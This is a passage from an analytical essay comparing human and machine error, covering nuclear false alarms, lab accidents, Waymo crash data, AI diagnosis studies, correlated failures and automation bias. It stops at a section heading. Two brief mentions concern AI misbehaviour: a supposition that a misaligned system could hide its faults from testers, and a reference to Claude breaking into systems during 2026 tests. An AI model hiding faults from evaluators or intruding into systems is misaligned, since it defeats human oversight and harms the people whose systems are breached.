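In *Agential Risks*, Torres doubts that a superintelligent AI would be careful and proposes an "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", according to which there is no strong connection between higher intelligence and avoiding errors. The evidence is that humans have the most developed brains of any animal, yet caused climate change and biodiversity loss without meaning to. They also added a long list of man-made dangers to a few improbable natural ones. A friendly superintelligence might likewise destroy humanity by accident.

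This evidence doesn't quite support the thesis. Chimpanzees can't build power stations, so the fact that they haven't warmed the climate isn't evidence of how careful they are. Torres's *Bulletin* article, published a few months later, cites studies that link general intelligence with fewer accidents and suggests cognitive enhancement as one way to reduce error. Moral enhancement probably wouldn't reduce error, since kind people don't seem to make fewer mistakes.

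The two articles are easier to reconcile if one separates the error rate from the harm each error does. An agent that errs a tenth as often as a person, but does a hundred times the damage with each error, causes ten times as much harm. Human history is decent evidence that more capable agents take on tasks where mistakes do more harm, but weak evidence that they make more mistakes.

### The Rees–Pinker wager

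In 2017 Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties, so the bet came to depend on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

The science writer Matt Ridley reports that Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The forecasting site Metaculus (2020) resolved a question on these terms as "No", which made Pinker the winner.

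The outcome of the bet is weak evidence about the virus's origin. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, acknowledged that winning did not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a lab leak at 0.6, so Pinker won despite thinking he was more likely than not wrong about the event itself. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory. Ridley, who favours that explanation, complains that most of the agencies had never taken a position. The rule for settling the bet therefore depended as much on the agencies' willingness to commit themselves as on the evidence.

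Later inquiries haven't settled the matter. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had come to favour a laboratory origin with low confidence after reanalysing existing intelligence, but still considered both explanations plausible. Members of an expert group advising the World Health Organization wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. But the group could not get the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). Error may already have caused one of the worst disasters of the century, but the question may never be resolved.

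### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The example of a doomsday button attributes all the danger to one person's action. Natalie Jones, in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), values work on error and terror but thinks it should be complemented by work on the institutions and economic systems that shape what individuals do. Some global harms involve neither a mistake nor an attack. For example, people burned fossil fuels for generations before scientists realised that this warmed the planet, and people who know it still burn them.

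In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have accidents however good their parts and staff are. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't follow at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetable mistake can wait a few days to be fixed. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, and the extra information made the operators more confused.

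Perrow also thought such systems create a management dilemma, because an organisation can't be fully decentralised and fully centralised at once. Operators need freedom to respond to surprises, which is a reason to decentralise, but a tightly coupled system requires everyone to act in step, which is a reason for central control.

Other researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that did dangerous work for long periods without a major accident. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Williams and Yampolskiy list traits that the psychologist Karl Weick found in them, including a high priority on safety, redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. On this view, leaders can solve the dilemma by setting common goals and habits from the centre, so that staff who share them can decide for themselves on the spot.

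Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, think the two theories mostly describe different stages in an organisation's life. A good safety record makes staff complacent, and they gradually depart from written procedures because their shortcuts usually work. When an emergency then requires everyone to coordinate closely again, they are no longer prepared. Shrivastava and colleagues also ask how soon an "inevitable" accident should happen, because one expected once in 10,000 years hardly matters to a plant that will close after 40.

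Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so a long period without one does not refute his theory. The reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, and if one of these has a disaster, they can say it had stopped being a high-reliability organisation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan sought a fairer test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He chose them as a hard case for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. The reliability researchers' view predicted that the archives would show few serious near misses and good evidence of learning from them, while Perrow's predicted many near misses, some of them started by the safety measures themselves.

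Sagan found many accidents and false alarms involving nuclear weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and signaled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been circling the radar so that they could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If a bomb had detonated and wrecked the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, as they would have expected in a Soviet strike.

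Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. His cases are strong evidence that safeguards can create new dangers and that a clean safety record can depend heavily on luck. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe was inevitable, since people or other safeguards stopped every incident in time.

Normal accident theory does not clearly show whether people or machines are more dangerous. A normal accident comes from the way a system's parts interact, so replacing a fallible person with a more accurate machine may not prevent it. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI components to cause more normal accidents by making systems harder for their operators to understand. That is plausible, but an AI that gave operators more time to decide would loosen the coupling between the system's parts and might prevent some accidents.

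### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A false warning of nuclear attack is a good case for comparing people with machines, because each has a definite job and investigators can sometimes establish which failed.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely reported a massive Soviet attack. According to UPI (2019), they had registered a drill as a real attack, and National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. The computers gave the false warning, but people had designed and run a system in which test data could reach the live displays. According to Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning appeared at four separate command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Missile crews went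 on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Another account by the Union of Concerned Scientists says that after six minutes satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The error was caught by a second machine and by people who waited for its data.

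Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that American warning systems malfunctioned three more times within months. On 3 June 1980 the computers reported 2,200 Soviet missiles, and by Kimball's account a military assistant phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and woke him at three in the morning. The National Security Archive places that call in 1979. Three days later the same false information reappeared. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines, but this time officers contained the alarm before it reached a threat assessment conference. A worn-out computer chip had failed. Officers caught the error by checking the warning sensors, which had detected nothing.

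The best-known case occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. A satellite reported one American launch and then four more. Petrov judged it a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the satellite system and that the ground radar showed nothing unusual. The satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as missile launches. Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss* reports that programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such signals.

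In 1983, then, Petrov correctly judged the machine's warning to be false, but it is less clear how much depended on him. Podvig, writing for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), questions the popular version in which Petrov alone averted a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it, and the ground radar would still have shown no missiles.

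In all three episodes, machines gave the false warnings and people declined to act on them. This is weak evidence that people are more reliable, because people had the job of judging alarms that machines raised, so any false alarm would be the machines' error and only people could get credit for rejecting it. The people also relied on other machines. Without satellites, sensors or radar to consult, the officers would have had little more than a hunch. Each time, a second source of information that didn't share the first one's fault gave people a way to check the warning, as in the example where a button needs two independent mistakes.

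People don't always provide that independence. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) suggests that another officer in Petrov's place might have trusted the warning. Kania contrasts Petrov with the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In Kania's account, the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much to object. The US Navy's investigation attributed more of the error to the crew, because Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while they reported it descending. On either account, a sound check on the crew or on Aegis would have done better than the two did together.

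### Estimating the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war

We can't estimate how likely a war was from three episodes. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate the annual probability that the United States or Russia would wrongly conclude that it was under attack and launch nuclear weapons in response, which would count as human error.

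The model uses a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. An alarm begins when one type of sensor detects a possible attack and operators confer about it. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, officers hold a threat assessment conference. If they still take it seriously, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983, American operators held 43 to 255 initial conferences a year, 999 in all. The figures used in the model imply that about six of these alarms led to a threat assessment conference.

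For each type of alarm, Barrett and colleagues multiply the number per year by the chance of each further failure needed for a war, and add up the results. For example, if second-stage alarms happened twice a year, one in 50 reached the president, and the president launched in one in ten of those cases, the rate would be 2 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.004 wars a year. For a rate *x*, the chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*), which is also about 0.4% here.

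It is hard to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If there have been *n* opportunities for a failure and no failures, Barrett and colleagues use a probability distribution whose average is 1/(*n* + 2). If only one false alarm had ever reached a leader, and that leader did not launch, the average estimated chance that the next leader to receive one would launch would be one in three. So when there are few cases, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption that all probabilities are equally likely.

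Since most of the inputs are uncertain, a computer drew values for them from plausible ranges 10,000 times. The resulting annual probability of war has a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%, and 90% of the results fall between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the mean is 1% and the median 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

The top of the main range is 350 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular figures. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also expect that they have missed some ways a war could start. RAND, a research organisation, has noted that the US government does not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk.

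The comparisons within the model are probably more useful than its totals. Under its assumptions, the two countries are in crisis for an average of only about 14 hours a year, but those hours account for roughly half of the mean risk. One reason is that the model assumes both countries normally require two types of sensor to agree before considering a launch, but only one during a crisis. A mistake by one type of sensor is then enough to make them consider a launch, at a time when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm.

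In the model, ordinary false alarms produce convincing but mistaken signs of attack at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 a year for nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country. This supports Torres's view for one kind of catastrophe, although the terrorism figure is based on a survey of experts and rough guesses about how closely such an attack would resemble a missile strike.

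Finally, Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The median annual probability fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. It fell because leaders had more time to find out that an alarm was false, even though neither their judgment nor their computers had improved, as one would expect from Perrow's idea of tight coupling.

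### Laboratory accidents

Laboratories handle dangerous pathogens far more often than governments receive warnings of nuclear attack, so laboratory accidents should provide more evidence about human error. Torres cites a suggestion that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may go back to a laboratory mistake in the 1970s, but the evidence for a mistake concerns an influenza epidemic in 1977. The virus that spread around the world that year was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although influenza normally changes much more over that long. Many scientists infer that the virus had been stored frozen in the meantime and that people reintroduced it through a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong.

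In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant worked on biological weapons, but the leak was an accident. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in separate incidents in 2003 and 2004. Only the Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory. In that outbreak nine people were infected, including two laboratory researchers, and one person died.

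Researchers have also tried to count incidents systematically. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis compiled a dataset of 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which accidents or deliberate acts exposed people to highly dangerous pathogens. A later review in *The Lancet Microbe*, by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, found reports of 309 laboratory-acquired infections from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. The two counts use different definitions, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

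Deliberate biological attacks by private groups and individuals have killed very few people. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 but killed nobody, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. The accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more people than both attacks combined. These cases support the view that error has done more harm than terrorism, if we leave out attacks by states, such as Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. We can't use them to work out how often laboratory workers make mistakes, because nobody has a good count of how many times they handle these pathogens safely.

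### Reading a record that contains no catastrophe

Near misses are hard to interpret because each one contains both a failure and a successful check. Using them to estimate the risk of catastrophe requires knowing how often the checks fail, and the record is too short to show that. Suppose about six American alarms reached the second stage in seven years and none led to a launch. Even if each such alarm had a 39% chance of starting a war, all six would still pass without a war about one time in 20. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that analysts can estimate the risk of an event that has never occurred by studying the sequences that could lead to it, but he thinks applying this method in depth to nuclear deterrence requires much more research.

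Long periods without a disaster are also evidence. Barrett and colleagues observe that four decades without a nuclear war between the two countries make their lower estimates more plausible. If the risk of inadvertent war were a steady 7% a year, the top of their range, the chance of going 40 years without one would be only about 5%. At their median of 0.9% a year, it would be about 70%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the top of the range, but it barely helps distinguish the median from anything lower.

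This reasoning breaks down for disasters that leave no survivors, because people can look back only on a history in which none has happened. If some possible worlds had a 5% annual risk of extinction and others had a 0.1% risk, people would still exist after 80 years in about 2% of the riskier worlds and 92% of the safer ones. In both kinds of world, those people would look back on a history without extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether people in this position may treat their own existence as evidence that they live in a safer world. The problem is much less serious for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors who could record it.

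Missing reports are a more ordinary difficulty. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Petrov's false alarm remained secret until the early 1990s. Much of the detailed evidence on false alarms is American because American archives are more open, so it doesn't show that American systems failed more often. In October 2026 a laboratory technician died in Irkutsk, and Russian officials gave the cause as a pneumonia of unknown origin. Common Dreams' *Something Else to Worry About*, an opinion article, cites a Russian news agency's report that she had broken a test tube containing plague bacteria. The next count of laboratory accidents may include or omit her death, depending on what the officials disclose.

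Advanced AI has no comparable record. In their supplement, Barrett and colleagues could assume that warning systems and launch procedures had stayed roughly the same since about 1975, so an alarm in 1980 was evidence about the risk in 2012. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. A misaligned system might also hide its faults from the people testing it, and records of nuclear alarms and laboratory accidents cannot show how often that would happen.

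## Error rates of people and machines at the same task

For tasks more routine than handling dangerous pathogens, such as driving or reading a scan, researchers often know how many times people did the task without a mistake, so they can compare people with machines directly.

### Errors divided by opportunities

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If pharmacists fill 10,000 prescriptions and get 30 wrong, their error rate is 0.3%. If colleagues catch 20 of those errors before a patient takes the wrong drug, the rate of errors that reach patients is 0.1%. Either rate can be used to compare the pharmacists with a machine, as long as the same type of rate is used for both and both fill the same mix of easy and hard prescriptions.

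Engineers who assess nuclear power stations need error rates for people as well as for pumps and valves, because operators' errors appear in the same fault trees. They get these rates from *human reliability analysis*, a field that developed in the 1960s. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) estimated that an operator picks the wrong control about three times in 1,000 when choosing from a group of similar-looking controls identified only by their labels.

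An analyst then adjusts the basic rate for the conditions. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has published step-by-step guidance for a simpler method called SPAR-H, which starts with an error rate of one in 1,000 for an ordinary action. High stress doubles the rate, and having only just enough time multiplies it by ten. An operator facing both conditions therefore has an estimated error rate of 0.001 × 2 × 10, or 2%. If there isn't enough time to do the task, the rate is 100%.

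These numbers rest partly on expert judgement, and early methods treated a person much like any other component that either works or fails. Later methods also allow for people noticing and correcting their own mistakes. The adjustments matter for comparisons with machines because they show that a person's error rate changes with conditions. A machine doesn't get frightened or tired, but its error rate can rise sharply when its inputs are unlike its training data. A comparison made on an ordinary day may therefore not hold in an emergency, and there are no real counts of errors to compare for decisions in a nuclear crisis.

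### Where the 94% figure comes from

Cerf and Waytz write that human error accounts for 98% of the more than six million car crashes in the United States each year. The more common figure is 94%, which Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) traces to a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, mentions a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents.

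NHTSA's investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash likely, which is often the last failure in the chain of events. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), they assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%. The agency warned that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

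Choosing one reason per crash leaves out other causes, such as bad lighting. The investigators also looked at the vehicles mostly from outside, so they could notice a bald tyre but would probably have missed many faults under the bonnet.

The 98% figure is harder to explain. Cerf and Waytz cite an NHTSA press release and a government poster about distracted driving, but the survey summary doesn't contain that number. One could reach 98% by subtracting only the 2% of crashes attributed to vehicles from 100%, but this would count crashes attributed to icy roads or unknown reasons as human error.

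Even if drivers' errors were necessary for 94% of crashes, automation would not necessarily prevent that many, because the software that replaces drivers makes errors of its own. Many of the drivers' "errors" are also choices. Among drivers assigned the critical reason for a crash, 41% had failed to notice something and 33% had made a bad decision, such as going too fast for the conditions. Software that perceives better than people can still make such decisions if its owners want to arrive sooner. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reanalysed crashes from the same survey. It estimated that driverless cars would prevent only about a third of them if all they did was perceive better than people and never become incapacitated. To prevent most of the rest, they would also have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

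### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Cerf and Waytz had to rely on a forecast of how much safer driverless cars would be, but there is now a large record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By Waymo's own analysis, these taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody was 95% lower. Waymo counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. It did not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

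Waymo compared its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, on the same types of road and excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts than in quiet ones, so Waymo gave more weight to human crash rates in the places where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This last correction is reasonable, but it affects the result somewhat. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

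Waymo has an interest in the results when it assesses its own cars, although its methods have been peer reviewed and other researchers can check its crash data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on only 64 driverless crashes and varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

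Both studies compare Waymo with an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Jacobs makes this point about the IIHS study in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, and adds that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The average driver is the right comparison for judging how Waymo affects a city's roads. The benefit is probably smaller for a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a Waymo instead.

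People also cause many of the crashes that Waymo's cars are in. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos from August 2025 to March 2026. Each caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. In one case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it would apparently exclude this one. The human data have the same gap, since police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit, but the omission may favor cars that tend to stop in odd places.

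Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, but its cars kept entering construction zones even after it made changes.

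Waymo then issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo had no fix yet, so it stopped the cars from using freeways. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed them to.

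None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so even a freeway analysis would not have counted them as crashes, though construction workers might reasonably be concerned about them. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, raises the separate problem that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

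There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. An independent study supports it, and the difference is too large for any one of these problems to explain. The evidence covers only one company's cars in a few mostly snowless cities, so it can't be extended to driverless cars in general.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Cerf and Waytz also claim that machines increasingly diagnose better than doctors, citing a review of 20 years of research in areas such as brain tumours. In many such studies, the machine has to label an image, which is a small part of a doctor's work. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested more of that work. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, describes how the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking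 questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The physicians were wrong nearly four times as often as the AI on the hard cases and about 2.7 times as often on the emergency ones.

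A 2025 Microsoft preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described an earlier version of the test. One language model held the patient's file and revealed a finding only when asked. If a physician or the AI ordered a test that was not in the file, the model made up a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis. The physicians in that version had no reference materials and got about 20% of the hard cases right. If the two studies are comparable, access to reference materials accounts for some but not most of the gap between people and AI.

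A simulation leaves out much that makes diagnosis difficult. Nobody has to examine a patient, notice that the patient is hiding something, or decide what to do when the waiting room is full, and an unnecessary simulated biopsy harms no one. The hard cases are also unusual by design, since journals rarely publish cases of common illnesses. A system that is good at finding rare diseases in such cases might diagnose them too often in ordinary patients. A generalist who saw one of these patients in real life would probably call a specialist.

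The emergency cases partly address the worry about unusual patients, since the AI still did much better than the generalists on them. So the study is good evidence that this AI reaches the right diagnosis more often than generalists do when both get their information from a simulation. It can't show how many patients would be better off if hospitals used the AI. To find that out, hospitals would have to run trials with real patients and record what happens to them, including the ones who turn out to have nothing wrong.

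### False news and security breaches

Two of Cerf and Waytz's other comparisons don't compare people with machines at the same task, although they may appear to.

*Human Error or AI: Comparing Two Sources of Risk from Advanced Technology* cites Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's 2018 study in *Science*, *The spread of true and false news online*, for the view that people are far more responsible than technology for spreading misinformation. The researchers studied about 126,000 stories that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to sort true stories from false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. To test whether bots explained this, they used software to detect automated accounts and compared the results with and without them. Bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, so the preference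 for false stories came from people.

This finding is narrower than the one Cerf and Waytz need. It explains why false stories spread further than true ones, but does not measure how much false news people and bots each spread in total. It also concerns who shares stories, which matters less if a machine wrote them. Language models that could write convincing false news cheaply arrived only after the study's data ended. People who share a false story may also believe it or know it is false, so the study can't separate error from malice.

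The security claim has a weaker basis. Cerf and Waytz write that human errors caused 95% of security breaches, and attribute this to a recent IBM study, citing a 2021 news article. The number appears to come from IBM's *2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index*, which found that human error was a contributing factor in over 95% of the incidents the company had investigated. Its examples included weak passwords, badly configured systems and opening an infected attachment. The later claim treats human error as the cause rather than a contributing factor, and describes a figure from about a decade earlier as recent.

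Malice often contributes to incidents attributed to human error, since people who send infected attachments usually do so on purpose. The share of breaches attributed to people also depends on the definition used; Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* put the proportion involving a "human element" at about 60%. Some of Cerf and Waytz's examples are not errors. Jack Teixeira, the national guardsman who posted classified documents in an online chat group, did so deliberately.

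More importantly, neither figure is an error rate. Nobody divided the breaches by the number of emails that employees handled safely, and no AI did the same jobs. Cerf and Waytz may well be right that people were the main problem in computer security in 2023. But their claim that the only worrying AI attacks were those that imitated people is out of date, as Claude's break-ins during tests in 2026 show.

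### More use can cancel a lower error rate

A machine that errs less often than a person can still do more harm in total if people use it much more. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would have as many injury crashes as the drivers they replaced if they drove about 5.6 times as far (1/0.18).

Waymo answers a version of this objection on its website, stating that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service led to a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. The 80% threshold doesn't follow from its figures, because the net effect depends on how many miles the taxis drive for each human mile they replace. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year and have 377 injury crashes. If driverless taxis replaced all of this driving, mileage would have to rise by about 460% to cancel the benefit. But if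 they replaced only 10 million miles and drove 60 million to do it, total mileage would rise by just 50% and there would be about 380 injury crashes, slightly more than before.

Luiza Hatlestad, a climate campaigner, argues in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026) that nearly half of the 121 million miles that Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. If a taxi drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger who would otherwise have driven, the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile is about 64%, which is still a large benefit. The benefit disappears if the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, because the taxi then replaces no human driving. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles empty, so empty miles reduce Waymo's advantage over them by less.

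The number of crashes can rise even when the cars are getting safer. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Crashes rose because the company had put more cars on the road. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

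A 5.6-fold increase in driving seems unlikely. Such an increase in use is much easier to imagine for software, since a company can run another copy without building a car. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice a tenth as often as a doctor but answers 100 times as many questions, it will give ten times as much wrong advice. It will also give a lot of good advice to people who could not have seen a doctor, so more errors need not mean more harm overall. Judging the overall harm requires knowing what those people would have done without the chatbot.

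### When every copy fails together

Two groups of machines can have the same error rate but differ greatly in how many machines fail on the worst day. Suppose a city depends on 1,000 automated systems. In one case, each system has a 0.1% chance of stopping on any given day, independently of the others. In the other, the systems never stop separately, but a shared fault has a 0.1% chance each day of stopping them all.

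| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which nothing stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more stop on a given day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Typical worst day in three years | 5 or 6 stopped | all 1,000 stopped, or none |

The two versions are equally bad on average if each stopped system does the same amount of harm however many others have stopped. But often each one does more harm when others have stopped too. A hospital with one broken ventilator can borrow another, but not if they all break. For such systems, the shared fault is much worse, even though the average number of stopped systems is the same and an inspector visiting on an ordinary day would think that version more reliable.

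Waymo has had several problems of this kind. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that its taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, drove into flooded streets and passed stopped school buses. Hatlestad reports that San Francisco's mayor has warned that large numbers of stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines in a real emergency. In July 2024 a human error at the security company CrowdStrike led to a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

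Human errors aren't fully independent either. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may share its mistakes, and pilots from different airlines misread the same display before the Strasbourg crash. But people usually vary more than copies of a program do. To compare a group of people with a group of machines, one therefore has to count the errors in each group and estimate how likely they are to coincide.

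### What automation does to the people who remain

People often stay to supervise a machine that takes over their task, and their error rate changes when their job does. Many comparisons miss this because they assume that a machine either replaces a person or doesn't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do poorly over long periods, and take over when something unusual goes wrong, by which time the job is harder and the operator is out of practice.

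Some evidence of this comes from medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22% afterwards. The drop is what we would expect if Bainbridge's argument is right, though the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

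*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is a separate effect that can appear immediately. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed the same events about 3% of the time, although both groups' instruments showed what was happening.

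Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. The researchers had chosen the wrong suggestions in advance, so the study can't show how often a real AI would mislead radiologists.

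People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, access to the language model GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores on written cases, though GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the physicians. Testing a doctor and an AI separately is therefore a poor way to predict how well they will do together, which matters for the partnership that Cerf and Waytz recommend.

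IIHS notes that systems that steer and brake but require a driver to stay alert carry different risks from Waymo's driverless cars, because supervising the systems is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much. Waymo's record is evidence for removing the driver entirely on certain streets, but it shouldn't be used to defend cars that drive themselves most of the time and rely on their owners to notice when they can't.

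### Correcting every copy at once

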